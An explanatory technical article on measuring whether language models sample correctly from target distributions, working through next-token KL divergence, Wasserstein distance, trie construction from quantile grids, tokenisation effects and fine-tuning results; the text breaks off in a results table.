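# Testing whether language models can sample from a specified probability distribution: next-token KL divergence and Wasserstein distance

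## What it means for a language model to sample from a distribution

Sampling from a probability distribution means producing values at random so that, over many draws, each value or range of values turns up as often as the distribution specifies. Numerical software can draw a number from a Gaussian distribution (the bell curve) with any chosen mean and spread in one line of code. A large language model will usually give a number too when a user asks for one in plain English, but a thousand such replies may not follow the target distribution, the one named in the prompt. Researchers have two main ways to test whether they do. They can use Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence to compare the model's probabilities for each next token (piece of text) with the probabilities the target implies. Or they can collect many replies and use Wasserstein-1 distance (W1) to measure how far the distribution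 of those replies is from the target.

### From the prompt to a number

*Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* (Baldelli, Kuriakose and colleagues, 2026) applies both tests to 12 models. The prompt opens with "Generate exactly ONE random number from a", then gives a distribution family and its parameters, such as a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. It ends with an instruction to output only the number. A distribution family is a type of distribution, such as Gaussian or Poisson, whose members differ only in their parameters.

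The model works on tokens, which are the words, word fragments, digits and punctuation marks in its vocabulary. Given the prompt, it computes a score, called a logit, for every token that could come next. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing by the total. For a simple example, suppose the answer can start with only three tokens, "0", a minus sign and "1", whose logits are 2, 1 and 0. Their probabilities are then 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Half of the target's values are negative, so the minus sign should have a probability of about 0.5 rather than 0.24.

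The model itself only computes a probability for each possible next token. The decoding software then draws one token at random according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again, repeating until it draws a special end token. Gu, De and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* that this draw happens outside the model. Every reply therefore relies on a working random number generator, but the generator only picks tokens, and the numbers those tokens form are not guaranteed to follow a Gaussian distribution.

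The person running the model can adjust how tokens are drawn. Temperature is a number by which the software divides all logits before the softmax. Values below 1 shift probability towards the tokens that were already likely (Wiegmann, Hagen and colleagues, 2024, *Text Generation*). In the toy model, a temperature of 0.5 raises the probability of "0" to 0.87 and lowers that of the minus sign to 0.12, while a temperature of 2 gives 0.51 and 0.31. Temperature never changes how the tokens rank by probability. Two other settings remove unlikely tokens. Top-k keeps only the *k* most probable tokens, and top-p keeps the smallest set of top tokens whose probabilities add up to at least *p*. Baldelli and colleagues set temperature and top-p both to 1, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged.

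### One prompt, one output distribution

The probability of a whole reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If the toy model writes "0" with probability 0.67, then a decimal point with probability 0.9, then "5" with probability 0.2, and then stops with probability 0.5, it replies "0.5" about 6% of the time. These probabilities form a distribution over all possible replies. Some replies state the same number, such as "0.5" and "0.50", so *Sample What You Say* (Arabi, Smith and Yadav, 2026) adds a parser, a rule that extracts the stated value from each reply. The model's probability for a value is then the sum of the probabilities of all replies from which the parser extracts that value.

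*String Seed of Thought* (Misaki and Akiba, 2025) describes a model's output as a function of the prompt, the temperature and a random seed. Varying the seed while keeping the prompt and temperature fixed produces a distribution of outputs. The model samples from the target distribution if the two distributions are equal.

Collecting more replies cannot close a gap between the model's distribution and the target. Zhao, Du and Wang (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players*, treat separate calls with the same prompt as independent draws from one stationary distribution. The measured error then has a fixed part, the distance from that distribution to the target, and a noise part, which halves when the number of draws quadruples. *A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts* (2026) reports the same pattern in survey simulations. Repeated runs of one model on one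 prompt gave nearly identical distributions of answers, so sampling noise could not explain why those answers differed from the human ones.

Arabi and colleagues asked a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, to flip a coin that lands heads with probability 0.005. The model put probability 0.678 on "Heads". The software sampled correctly from the model's probabilities, but those probabilities were wrong. Changing the temperature could not have fixed them, because dividing the logits by a positive number doesn't change which side is more likely, and heads would still have been more likely than tails.

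Many recent models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, and Gu and colleagues note that the model may already have chosen a value in that reasoning. If the reasoning ends with a decision for 0.37, the model will give the tokens of "0.37" a probability close to 1, which doesn't show how often it would choose other values in other runs. The model still has an output distribution, summed over all possible chains of reasoning, but in practice experimenters can only estimate it by collecting answers. Baldelli and colleagues therefore switch reasoning off.

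The other, smaller complication is that the "fixed" probabilities can vary slightly on a shared server, though this hardly matters compared with an error like the one on the coin. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that the outputs of hosted models vary even at temperature 0, where the software always takes the most probable token. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) traces most of this variation to the server processing requests in batches of different sizes, which changes the order of the arithmetic.

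### Five ideas for comparing distributions

A four-sided die illustrates the comparisons. The target gives each side a probability of 0.25. Of two hypothetical models, model A gives its highest probability to side 3 and model B to side 4.

| Value | Target | Model A | Model B | Target, cumulative | A, cumulative | B, cumulative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
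| 2 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.40 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The last three columns show the **cumulative distribution function** (CDF), which is the probability of drawing a given value or a lower one. Model A's probability of rolling 2 or less is 0.30, but the target is 0.50.

A **quantile** is the smallest value at which the CDF reaches a given probability. The 50% quantile, or median, is 2 for the target, 3 for model A and 4 for model B. For the Gaussian example above, the 95% quantile is about 1.64, so one draw in twenty should exceed that.

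Arabi and colleagues describe **total variation distance** as the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same set of outcomes. For model A, that set contains only side 3, where the probabilities are 0.60 and 0.25, so the distance is 0.35. The distance ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no outcome in common.

**KL divergence** is the average, weighted by the target's probabilities, of the logarithm of each outcome's target probability divided by its model probability. Model A's probabilities are too low by a factor of 2.5 for sides 1 and 4 and 1.25 for side 2, and too high by a factor of 2.4 for side 3, which gives a KL divergence of 0.295 nats (natural-logarithm units). A value of zero means the two distributions match exactly. Swapping them generally gives a different number.

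**W1** is the least average distance that probability must move to turn one distribution into the other. Model A has a surplus of 0.35 on side 3. Moving 0.15 of it two steps to side 1, 0.05 one step to side 2 and 0.15 one step to side 4 gives a W1 of 0.30 + 0.05 + 0.15 = 0.50. Adding the absolute differences between the two cumulative columns gives the same result, 0.15 + 0.20 + 0.15 = 0.50. Zhao and colleagues calculate W1 this second way, as the area between the two CDFs.

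For model B, total variation is still 0.35 and KL divergence is still 0.295, because neither measure depends on how far apart the sides are. W1 rises to 0.70 because the surplus probability is now at the end of the scale and must be moved farther.

### Independent requests and batch generation

The discussion so far assumes that the model produces one number per call. Zhao and colleagues call this protocol *independent requests*. A thousand samples, for example, require a thousand separate calls with the same prompt and no shared context. In *batch generation*, the model is given one prompt for all thousand numbers and writes them one after another in a single response.

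Batched and independent requests test different things, because each number in a batch depends on those before it. After writing a run of positive values, a model can compensate with negative ones, which may improve the overall spread but make the individual draws less random. For example, a list that repeats the digits 0 to 9 in order a hundred times matches a uniform distribution exactly, but the next digit is always predictable. Gu and colleagues found batches that repeated every ten values. Independent requests prevent the model from using earlier draws to choose later ones, and they match uses in which each answer comes from a separate call.

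The distinction is as old as the question itself. Renda, Hopkins and Carbin (2023), in *Can LLMs Generate Random Numbers?*, a workshop paper from MIT, introduced it under the names non-autoregressive and autoregressive sampling. Practitioners were by then drawing repeatedly from language models to make training data and mock interview answers, with little evidence that the draws followed any intended distribution. The three authors chose two tasks with known targets: two-digit decimals spread evenly between 0 and 1, and sentences from a tiny grammar with a set probability for every rule. For single completions they did not need to draw anything. They took openly available models, computed the probability of each candidate from 0.00 to 0.99, and measured the error by total variation distance. Many of the models struggled to reproduce the targets. (Later papers cite the work under either Renda's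 or Hopkins's name; the two contributed equally and flipped a coin for the order.)

### How this differs from confidence calibration

Renda and colleagues called calibration the closest existing notion but thought it insufficient. In the usual sense, a model is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. This assumes that there is a right answer, but a request for a random number has none. Every value the target distribution allows is acceptable on its own, and only the frequencies can be wrong. A model could have perfectly calibrated confidence on factual questions and still say 7 whenever someone asks for a number from 1 to 10. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, got that answer from OpenAI's GPT-4o in 97% of calls. Misaki and Akiba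 also distinguish between the two problems. Baldelli and colleagues, however, use "calibration" to mean the match between output probabilities and a target distribution.

Describing a distribution is a separate skill from sampling from it. When Jang and colleagues specified a 70/30 split between two options, GPT-4o stated the split correctly but then chose the first option in all 200 separate calls.

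### Why not use a random number generator?

If a distribution is specified explicitly, one should sample from it with a pseudo-random generator rather than a language model. Baldelli and colleagues agree, noting that the generator uses less compute and is exact. According to Zhao and colleagues, the mainstream practice is to have the language model write a few lines of Python that call numpy.random, a standard library for random sampling.

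A better reason to want this ability is that it would let models handle requests that a random number generator can't, such as Baldelli and colleagues' example, "Tell me a random city." The user would have to supply a list of cities and their weights before a generator could help. However, nobody can say exactly what the right distribution is for such a request. Researchers therefore test models on distributions such as Gaussians, where they know what the answers should look like, even though hardly anyone needs a language model to generate Gaussian numbers.

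In a more practical case, some researchers replace survey respondents with a language model that plays one described person per call. Jang and colleagues observe that this treats each call as an independent draw from that person's possible answers. If people who fit a description would split 60 to 40 on a question but the model always gives the more likely answer, the simulated group will be unanimous. Özkan (2026), in *Distribution-First Population Simulation*, based simulated individuals on 2,414 real respondents to the World Values Survey and found that the simulated answers concentrated on one default.

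Zhao and colleagues also give synthetic data and exam questions as examples. The correct option in a multiple-choice test should be A, B, C and D equally often, or test-takers can exploit the pattern. Prompts written to produce a set of images may need a prescribed mix of gender and ethnicity. These examples are somewhat weaker, since a programmer who foresees the problem can sample the letter or attribute in ordinary code and insert it into the prompt. The distribution of any attribute the programmer didn't anticipate still depends on the model.

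*Mutual Debiasing via Dual-Seed Comparison for Probabilistic Sampling in Large Language Models* (2026) also makes an argument from principle, that a model which must call a script for a basic random draw "has merely memorized the vocabulary of probability". That may be true, but it doesn't matter to a user who only wants good random numbers.

Agents, which are models that take actions on their own, sometimes have to be unpredictable. Gu and colleagues describe a security agent that inspects one of four servers at each request while an attacker watches its choices. The agent does best by inspecting all four equally often, which limits the attacker to a 75% success rate. If it almost never inspects one server, the attacker can target that server and nearly always succeed. The agent could call a random number generator, but this can also go wrong. When Gu and colleagues let Google's Gemini models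 run code for each draw, the results became deterministic, possibly because the execution environment started every run from the same seed. The remedy was to tell the models explicitly to seed the generator afresh, for example from the clock. Gemini 3.0 Pro followed this instruction reliably, but Gemini 2.5 did not always do so.

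## Turning a target distribution into target probabilities for each token

A Gaussian distribution gives probabilities for ranges of real numbers, while a language model gives them for tokens. Comparing the two token by token requires knowing how probable each next token would be if the model sampled from the target perfectly. To work this out, Baldelli and colleagues first replace the target distribution with a finite list of number strings, each with its own probability. They then split the strings into tokens and add up the probabilities of all strings that begin with the same tokens.

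### From a continuous distribution to a list of strings

A continuous distribution gives every real number a probability of zero, so a string such as "0.50000" can have a positive probability only if it stands for a small interval. *Numeracy for Language Models* (2018) takes this approach, defining the probability of a numeral as the probability of all the values that round to it. This equals the CDF evaluated half a unit of the last decimal place above the numeral, minus the CDF evaluated the same distance below.

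Baldelli and colleagues give each value of a continuous distribution one canonical output, which is the value written with exactly five decimals. Their construction works as follows for a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

1. Cut the distribution at its 0.1% and 99.9% quantiles, which are about −3.09 and 3.09. If the distribution has hard limits, as a beta distribution has at 0 and 1, the range must also stay inside them.
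2. List every number with five decimals in that range. This gives about 618,000 grid points.
3. If the grid has more points than a fixed maximum, keep an evenly spaced selection that includes both ends. The maximum for evaluation is 16,384, so about one point in 38 remains and neighbours lie roughly 0.00038 apart.
4. Place a boundary halfway between each pair of neighbours, and give each point the probability that falls between its two boundaries. This is a difference of two CDF values. Points near 0 get about 0.00015 each.
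5. Add the probability below the range to the first point and the probability above it to the last, so that the total is 1.

The last step leaves a small spike at each end. The two edge strings each have a probability of about 0.001, more than six times that of a string near the peak of the bell curve and almost 800 times that of the string next to each of them.

At five decimals, thinning affects every continuous target in the benchmark, because each has a range wider than about 0.16 and so exceeds the maximum number of values.

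Integer distributions need no decimal grid. If the distribution has a finite set of possible values, as a binomial does, Baldelli and colleagues list them all with their exact probabilities. Otherwise they take bounds from the quantiles, cap the list if it is still too long, and add the remaining upper tail to the last value. Take a Poisson distribution with mean 4 and a cut at the 99.9% quantile. The list then runs from 0 to 11, and the probability of 11 rises from 0.0019 to 0.0028 because it now includes 12 and everything above. (Their rule covers only the upper tail. The one integer family in the benchmark without a lower limit is the Skellam distribution, the difference between two Poisson counts.)

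### Building the token trie

The second stage uses a trie, a tree in which strings with the same beginning share a branch until they diverge. Here the branches consist of tokens. The program takes each canonical output, splits it with the model's own tokeniser and appends the end token. It then walks along the sequence from the start and adds the output's probability to a running total at every step. When it has done this for all outputs, it can read off the target probability of a token *v* after a prefix *p*, meaning the tokens written so far:

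q(v | p) = M(p, v) / M(p)

M(p) is the total probability of all canonical outputs whose tokens begin with *p*, and M(p, v) is the total for those that begin with *p* followed by *v*. A token has a target probability of zero if it doesn't follow *p* in any of the listed outputs.

For example, suppose the target gives the values 10, 11, 20 and 21 a probability of 1/4 each, and the tokeniser turns each digit into one token.

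| Prefix p | Outputs that begin with p | M(p) | q for each possible next token |
|---|---|---|---|
| (nothing yet) | 10, 11, 20, 21 | 1 | "1": 1/2; "2": 1/2 |
| 1 | 10, 11 | 1/2 | "0": 1/2; "1": 1/2 |
| 2 | 20, 21 | 1/2 | "0": 1/2; "1": 1/2 |
| 10 | 10 | 1/4 | end: 1 |
| 11 | 11 | 1/4 | end: 1 |
| 20 | 20 | 1/4 | end: 1 |
| 21 | 21 | 1/4 | end: 1 |

The outputs 10 and 11 begin with "1" and have a combined probability of 1/2, so q("1") is 1/2. The output 10 has probability 1/4, so q("0" | "1") is (1/4)/(1/2) = 1/2. After two digits, only the end token is possible.

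Multiplying the target token probabilities along a branch recovers the original probability. For 10, the product is 1/2 × 1/2 × 1 = 1/4. This works for every trie because each intermediate M(p) is the numerator of one factor and the denominator of the next, so it cancels. A model that matched every q would therefore sample from the listed distribution exactly.

The q values depend on the tokeniser as well as the target. If the vocabulary had single tokens for "10", "11", "20" and "21", the trie would branch four ways at the start, with 1/4 on each token, and then end. The distribution over values would be the same, but there would be two positions to compare instead of three. *Transducing Language Models* (2026) notes more generally that next-token probabilities are not directly comparable between models that tokenise differently.

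### Why each output needs an end token

The end token is essential when one output is the beginning of another, though it seems redundant in the four-value example, where every output has two digits. A model has to write "1" before it can write "10", so without an end token the probability of "10" could never exceed that of "1", even if the target required it. Zhang, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2024), in *Forcing Diffuse Distributions out of Language Models*, encountered this problem when they trained models on whole answers weighted by target probabilities, and they also recommend an end token. Requeima, Bronskill and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Processes*, put a terminal token after every number so that the probability of 12 doesn't include the probabilities of 120 to 129, 1,200 to 1,299 and so on.

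The Poisson distribution with mean 4 illustrates the role of the end token in the trie. If the model writes integers without decimals, the outputs that begin with "1" are 1, 10 and 11. The value 1 has a probability of 0.073, and the other two have a combined probability of 0.008. After "1", the end token should therefore have a probability of about 0.90, and the digits "0" and "1" should share the rest. With five-decimal outputs, no canonical output is the beginning of another, so the end token has a target probability of 1 after the fifth decimal and 0 everywhere before it.

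### What the construction costs

Baldelli and colleagues measured time and memory for different numbers of decimals. These figures are for a maximum of 16,384 points, with times averaged over their prompts and memory given for the most demanding prompt.

| Decimals | Memory for the list of outputs (MB) | Time to build the trie (s) | Memory for the trie (MB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.2 | 0.43 | 27.5 |
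| 3 | 24.5 | 1.08 | 40.7 |
| 4 | 243 | 1.84 | 49.8 |
| 5 | 2,429 | 2.30 | 69.6 |
| 6 | 24,285 | 2.69 | 76.7 |

Each extra decimal multiplies the list's memory by roughly ten, so six decimals would take about 24 GB. The trie's size depends mainly on the number of points. At five decimals, raising the maximum number of points from 1,001 to 16,384 increases the building time from 0.16 to 2.30 seconds and the trie's memory from 4.4 to 69.6 MB. The list's memory hardly changes, which suggests that the code builds the full decimal grid before thinning it.

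Most of this computation is avoidable. In *Training Autoregressive Language Models on Rounded, Bounded, and Censored Numerical Labels*, Yan, Miao and colleagues (2026) use the fact that fixed-width numbers that start with the same digits form an unbroken interval. To find the probability that a model gives to the 448 whole numbers from 237 to 684, they need only five sets of next-digit probabilities: one for each digit of 237 and 684, with the first set shared. Peak memory for training with short prompts stayed between 11.2 and 11.3 GiB when they expanded the range of possible outputs from 100 values to a million.

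The same shortcut would work for the target. All values that start with "0.3" lie between 0.3 and 0.4, so q("3" | "0.") for the standard Gaussian is the probability of that interval divided by the probability of the interval from 0 to 1, or 0.0375 / 0.3413 ≈ 0.11 (ignoring rounding at the boundaries). This calculation needs only two CDF differences, so there is no list of values to enumerate or thin. Enumeration, however, works with any list of strings, including outcomes that have no numerical order.

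### What the list distorts

Thinning hardly changes the target probabilities for the first few digits but greatly changes those for the last ones. In the standard Gaussian example, about 26 canonical outputs begin with "0.12", two or three begin with "0.123", and at most one begins with "0.1234". When one does, the trie gives its fifth decimal digit a target probability of 1, although all ten digits would be almost equally likely under the real Gaussian. Roughly 97% of the five-decimal numbers in the range do not appear in the trie. A model that sampled perfectly from the Gaussian would therefore still show some KL divergence from these targets.

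Heavy tails cause a different problem, which Baldelli and colleagues list among their limitations. Their benchmark includes a Cauchy distribution with centre 3.5 and scale 3, which is bell-shaped like a Gaussian but produces extreme values far more often. Half of its draws fall between 0.5 and 6.5, but its 0.1% and 99.9% quantiles are about −951 and 958. The 16,384 evenly spaced points have to cover that whole range, so they are about 0.12 apart, and only about 50 of them fall in the middle half of the distribution. For the standard Gaussian, about 3,600 points fall in the middle half.

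The Cauchy target loses its tails. One draw in a thousand should exceed 958, and half of those should exceed about 1,900, but the list replaces them all with the single value at its upper edge. Because the trie has no targets for larger values, a comparison based on it can't distinguish a model with the correct upper tail from one that never produces a value beyond the edge.

### Other ways of writing the same number

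The trie contains one spelling for each value, but the parser that Baldelli and colleagues use for collected outputs accepts any finite number in decimal or scientific notation. The parser counts "0.5" as a valid sample, but in the trie the end token has a target probability of zero after "0.5" because four more digits should follow. The prompt asks for a random number without mentioning five decimals, so the token-level comparison tests a formatting convention as well as the distribution.

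There are several alternatives, each with a drawback. *Numeracy for Language Models* also treats the number of decimals as random, so "0.5" and "0.50" can each have some probability. A sampling test that did this would need a target for the number of decimals, which the prompt doesn't supply. *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans* (2024) uses models' probabilities for the numbers from 0 to 100 and puts any probability outside the permitted strings in an extra bin labelled −1. The bin shows how much probability fell outside those strings, but not how much of it belonged to legitimate answers in another format.

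Yan and colleagues restrict the softmax to the digit tokens and end the number after a fixed length, so all the probability falls on permitted outputs. The result describes a model under that restriction, but an ordinary user samples from the full vocabulary.

Adding a terminal token doesn't fully solve the problem either. Requeima and colleagues point out that the probability of "12" followed by the terminal token may not equal the probability the model gives to values from 12 to 13, because the former excludes replies such as "12.5". They compared the resulting distribution with actual samples and found the match close enough for their purposes.

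### Other ways of splitting the same string

Even one spelling can correspond to several token sequences. Most current models use byte-pair encoding, which, as *Broken Tokens?* (2025) explains, starts from single bytes and applies a learned list of merges in a fixed order. The tokeniser therefore always splits a given text in the same way, called the canonical tokenisation, but the model can generate other splits. If the vocabulary contains "1", "0" and "10", the tokeniser encodes 10 as one token, while the model can produce "1" and then "0", which the user sees as the same number. The trie contains only the canonical split, so after the token "1" it gives "0" a target probability of zero.

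The number of possible splits grows exponentially with the length of the text, but it stays manageable for numbers. For example, if every string of one to three digits has its own token, five digits can be split in 13 ways. If the only digit tokens are single digits, a string of digits can be split in only one way.

*You should evaluate your language model on marginal likelihood over tokenisations* (2021) argues for scoring a string by summing the probabilities of all its splits into tokens. *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings* (2025) explains that the probabilities of the canonical sequences alone can add up to less than 1, because the softmax gives every token sequence a probability above zero. However, *Where is the signal in tokenization space?* (2024) proves that computing the full sum is #P-hard in general, which makes an efficient exact method very unlikely.

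The missing share is usually small. The same work found that the canonical split carried nearly all of a string's probability in most of the cases it examined. *Should you marginalize over possible tokenizations?* (Chirkova, Kruszewski and colleagues, 2023) estimated the total probability across splits by sampling and found that ignoring the other splits changed the log-likelihood by no more than 0.5% in most cases, with larger gaps for text with long, complex words. How well these results carry over to digits is less certain, but a number with only a few splits is easy to check directly. For the tests described here, counting only one spelling of each number is probably the more serious omission, since a model can easily give "0.5" a higher probability than "0.50000".

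## Logit-level KL divergence, step by step

The trie gives the target probability q(v | p) of each next token *v* after each prefix *p*. The model's probability for the same token, given the prompt and that prefix, is π(v | p). Logit KL measures the difference between these two distributions at each prefix, then averages over prefixes.

### The formula and the routine

The divergence at a single prefix is

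D(p) = Σ q(v | p) × ln( q(v | p) / π(v | p) )

where the sum runs over the tokens that follow *p* in the trie. Tokens outside the trie have no term in the sum, but any probability the model gives them is missing from the tokens inside it, which raises D(p).

Baldelli and colleagues evaluate a prompt as follows.

1. Draw four canonical outputs at random from the target list.
2. Feed the model the prompt followed by each output, and read its next-token probabilities at every position, including the last, where the end token should come.
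3. Calculate D(p) at each position.
4. Average over the positions of the four outputs.

They then average the scores within each distribution family and across families. In this test, the model only processes four short texts per prompt and generates nothing, whereas the sample-based test needs 1,000 replies.

Take the four-value example again, in which 10, 11, 20 and 21 each have a target probability of 1/4 and each digit is one token. Suppose a model starts with "1" with probability 0.9 and with "2" with probability 0.1, but gets the second digit and the end token right. At the first position,

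D = ½ ln(0.5 / 0.9) + ½ ln(0.5 / 0.1) = −0.294 + 0.805 = 0.511 nats.

D is zero at the other two positions, so the score is 0.511 / 3, or about 0.17 nats per position.

Summing over all possible next tokens reduces noise, because every draw then gives the same value, 0.511. If the test used only the tokens in the drawn outputs, an output that starts with "1" would contribute −0.588 and one that starts with "2" would contribute 1.609, so the average of four draws could easily be misleading.

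Some noise remains, because four outputs pass through few branches of the trie. One Gaussian in the benchmark has mean 3.5 and standard deviation 3, so about 12% of its values are negative. There is a 60% chance that none of the four outputs is negative, in which case the test checks the probability the model gives to a minus sign, but not what the model would write after it.

### From positions to whole answers

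The model in the example gives 10 and 11 a probability of 0.45 each, and 20 and 21 a probability of 0.05 each. The KL divergence between whole answers is therefore ½ ln(0.25 / 0.45) + ½ ln(0.25 / 0.05), which is again 0.511. The two calculations agree for every trie because of the chain rule for KL divergence.

To prove it, start from the whole-answer divergence, which Zhang and colleagues use as their measure:

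KL(P ‖ π) = Σ P(y) × ln( P(y) / π(y) )

P(y) is the target probability of output *y*, and π(y) is the model's. Each is a product of token probabilities, so the logarithm of their ratio is a sum with one term, ln( q(v | p) / π(v | p) ), for each token in *y*. The term for token *v* after prefix *p* occurs in every output that begins with *p* followed by *v*. Those outputs have a total probability of M(p, v), which equals M(p) × q(v | p). Collecting the terms for each prefix gives

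KL(P ‖ π) = Σ M(p) × D(p)

with the sum now running over all prefixes. An output drawn from the target passes through prefix *p* with probability M(p). The sum of D(p) along a drawn output is therefore, on average, exactly the whole-answer divergence.

Baldelli and colleagues divide that sum by the number of positions. This only changes the scale if all outputs have the same number of tokens. Otherwise, it also gives errors in shorter outputs more weight. A first-digit error of 0.511 nats adds 0.26 to the score of a one-digit integer, which has two positions (the digit and the end token), but only 0.06 to that of a number such as 0.12345, which has eight. Integer distributions therefore have more influence on an average across families than is proportional to their share of the prompts.

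Exponentiating a per-position score gives a ratio, which is easier to interpret. Before any training on sampling, Gemma-3-27B-it scored 7.67 on the 24 prompts with unseen parameter settings. Since e^7.67 is about 2,100, tokens from the target distribution were typically about 2,100 times less probable under the model than under the target. Yet 98% of its replies to those prompts were valid numbers.

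### Shape and format in one score

A model can give usable numbers and still score badly, because the score also depends on how it writes them. Let *c* be the total probability that the model gives to all outputs on the target list. Dividing the model's probabilities for those outputs by *c* gives a proper distribution over the list, π_c. Since π(y) = c × π_c(y), the whole-answer divergence splits into two parts:

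KL(P ‖ π) = KL(P ‖ π_c) − ln c

The first part, shape, measures how well the model divides its probability among the listed outputs. The second part, format, depends only on how often the model produces any of the listed outputs.

Suppose the model in the example writes its answers in a form like "10.0" or "20.0" half the time. Its shape error is still 0.511, but *c* is now 0.5, which adds 0.693 and brings the total to 1.204. A second model chooses among the four values perfectly but writes them in the expected form only 30% of the time, so its total is −ln 0.3, or 1.204. The two models have the same whole-answer score, even though the first strongly favours the wrong values and the second has no fault that a user would notice.

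The benchmark's prompt doesn't ask for five decimals, so untrained models may have a very small *c* on continuous targets. If a perfect sampler wrote two decimals in 99 replies out of 100, the format term alone would be at least 4.6 nats per answer. The term is the same whether the other replies are "0.50" or a refusal.

The end token is also part of the format. Many chat models end a reply with a special marker that differs from the general end-of-text token. Baldelli and colleagues write only that they append "EOS" (end of sequence), which could mean either. If a test used the token that a model rarely produces, and the model gave it a probability of one in ten billion, this would add 23 nats at the last position. The score would rise by 2.9 for an eight-position decimal and by 11.5 for a one-digit integer.

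Fine-tuning reduced logit KL by roughly a factor of ten in most models. Baldelli and colleagues trained models either on the probabilities q (soft-target fine-tuning) or on answers drawn from the target (hard-target fine-tuning). Both methods use five-decimal outputs, so some of the improvement must come from learning the format, but the published scores don't show how much. For this reason, their primary measure is W1, which they calculate from parsed values. Because W1 also fell, they conclude that training improved more than formatting.

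Separating the two parts would require no extra measurements. At each position, one can add up the model's probabilities for the tokens in the trie and report the logarithm of that total separately from the rest of D(p). The position-level parts don't individually equal the whole-answer parts above, but they have the same sum and would show whether a high score was mainly due to format.

### Why missing outcomes cost so much

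KL(target ‖ model) weights each outcome's log(target/model) by its target probability, so an outcome with high target probability that the model almost never produces adds a lot to the divergence.

Suppose a model rarely or never answers 21 and divides the rest of its probability equally among 10, 11 and 20. If 21 has a probability of one in a thousand, the divergence is 1.17 nats. At one in a million it is 2.89 nats, and at zero it is infinite. A user who saw a few hundred answers couldn't tell these three models apart, and total variation distance is about 0.25 for all three.

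The opposite direction, KL(model ‖ target), weights each outcome by the model's probability, so an outcome that the model never produces adds nothing directly to the divergence. It would be only 0.29 nats for a model that never answered 21. A worse problem is that it would be infinite for every model, because the softmax gives every token some probability. Every model therefore has a small chance of writing "10.5" or "hello", which have a target probability of zero. The forward direction stays finite as long as the model's probabilities are above zero.

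This sensitivity also affects the comparison between the two training methods. Soft-target fine-tuning used lists of at most 1,001 values, while the evaluation list has up to 16,384. A model that reproduced the shorter list perfectly would assign zero probability to most of the longer one, so its evaluation score would be infinite. Real models don't learn the list that exactly, but Baldelli and colleagues acknowledge that the evaluation is stricter than the soft-target training.

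### A perfect sampler scores above zero

Because the evaluation list omits most five-decimal numbers, even a sampler that follows the true Gaussian and always writes five decimals has a positive score. For the standard Gaussian, the list includes about one in 38 of these numbers, so the sampler writes a listed number with probability about 1/38. Its shape error is close to zero, but its format term is ln 38, or about 3.6 nats per answer.

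Nearly all of this divergence comes from the last two digits, where thinning leaves few of the ten possible values. The fifth decimal contributes about 2.3 nats and the fourth about 1.3. With one digit per token, an output has eight positions, or nine if it is negative, so the divergence per position is about 0.43 nats.

That is close to the scores of the best trained models. On the unseen parameter settings, Qwen3-14B scored 0.454 after hard-target fine-tuning, Gemma-3-27B-it 0.455 and Gemma-3-12B-it 0.459. However, the 24 targets in that test differ from the standard Gaussian, and the Llama and GPT-OSS models scored between 0.74 and 0.85. The calculation has to be repeated for each target and each way of tokenising digits to find out whether thinning explains these figures.

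### How tokenisers change the score

A tokeniser that puts several digits in one token produces fewer positions, which raises the score because the same whole-answer divergence is divided by a smaller number. If each value in the four-value example were a single token, the same model's score would rise from 0.17 to 0.511 / 2, or about 0.26.

The 12 models fall into two groups by how they split numbers into tokens. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) reports that Qwen3 splits numbers mostly character by character, including the decimal point. *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States* (2026) lists one token per digit for both Qwen and Gemma, but a single token for "100" in Llama-3. *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026) reports that newer Llama versions and OpenAI's open-weight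 GPT models have a token for every number of one to three digits, and describes GPT-style tokenisers as grouping digits from the left. *Tokenization counts* (2024) had earlier found the same grouping in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Grouping from the left splits the decimals 12345 into "123" and "45". If the decimal point is a separate token, 0.12345 has five positions in Llama and GPT-OSS and eight in Qwen and Gemma, counting the end token.

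The next table gives the estimated score of a perfect five-decimal sampler under both schemes. The calculation treats the parameters of the exponential and gamma distributions as rates and accounts for minus signs and longer integer parts.

| Target | Width of range | Five-decimal numbers per listed output | Nats per answer | Score, one digit per token | Score, up to three digits per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
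| Standard Gaussian (not in the test) | 6.2 | 38 | 3.6 | 0.43 | 0.67 |
| Beta, both parameters 7 | 0.71 | 4.3 | 1.5 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Gaussian, mean 3.5, standard deviation 3 | 18.5 | 113 | 4.7 | 0.58 | 0.93 |
| Cauchy, centre 3.5, scale 3 | 1,910 | 11,700 | 9.4 | 1.12 | 1.81 |
| Log-normal, μ = 2.5, σ = 2 | 5,890 | 35,900 | 10.5 | 1.22 | 2.10 |
| The six integer distributions | – | – | about 0 | about 0 | about 0 |
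| Average of all 24 test settings | – | – | – | 0.42 | 0.69 |

The averages are close to what Baldelli and colleagues measured after hard-target fine-tuning:

| Model | Digits per token | Measured score | Estimate for a perfect sampler | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 1 | 0.519 | 0.42 | 0.10 |
| Qwen3-14B | 1 | 0.454 | 0.42 | 0.03 |
| Gemma-3-1B-it | 1 | 0.539 | 0.42 | 0.12 |
| Gemma-3-12B-it | 1 | 0.459 | 0.42 | 0.04 |
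| Llama-3.2-1B-it | up to 3 | 0.847 | 0.69 | 0.16 |
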